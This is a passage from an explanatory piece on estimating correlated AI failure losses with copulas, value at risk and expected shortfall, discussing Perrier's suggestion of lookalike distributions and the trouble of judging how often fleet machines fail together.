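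The choice of copula can greatly change the estimated chance that two stages go badly together. Suppose that each stage has a very bad result 1 percent of the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of a very bad result in one is still 1 percent when the other has one. If they have a rank correlation of 0.5 by Kendall's measure, that chance is about 27 percent with a Gaussian copula, which uses the dependence of the normal distribution, and about 59 percent with a Gumbel copula. The two models would produce similar results on ordinary days, so an analyst would need data from many extreme days to tell them apart.

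Perrier summarises the simulated distribution of total losses with the value at risk and the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in cases worse than the value at risk. For the 1,000 hypothetical houses, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases is 0.7 percent if errors are independent and 9.2 percent if $c=0.2$.

Few companies have enough records of AI failures to fit such a model. Perrier suggests starting with a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process, such as older warehouse machinery, adding a small chance of extreme failure, and updating the result as data arrive. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often one machine or car fails. It is less helpful for estimating how likely machines are to fail together, because older machines may not share the software that makes a whole fleet respond to a dark traffic signal in the same way. A company using the method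 would have to set this dependence largely by judgement, but it could test how much its worst losses change if the dependence is stronger than assumed.
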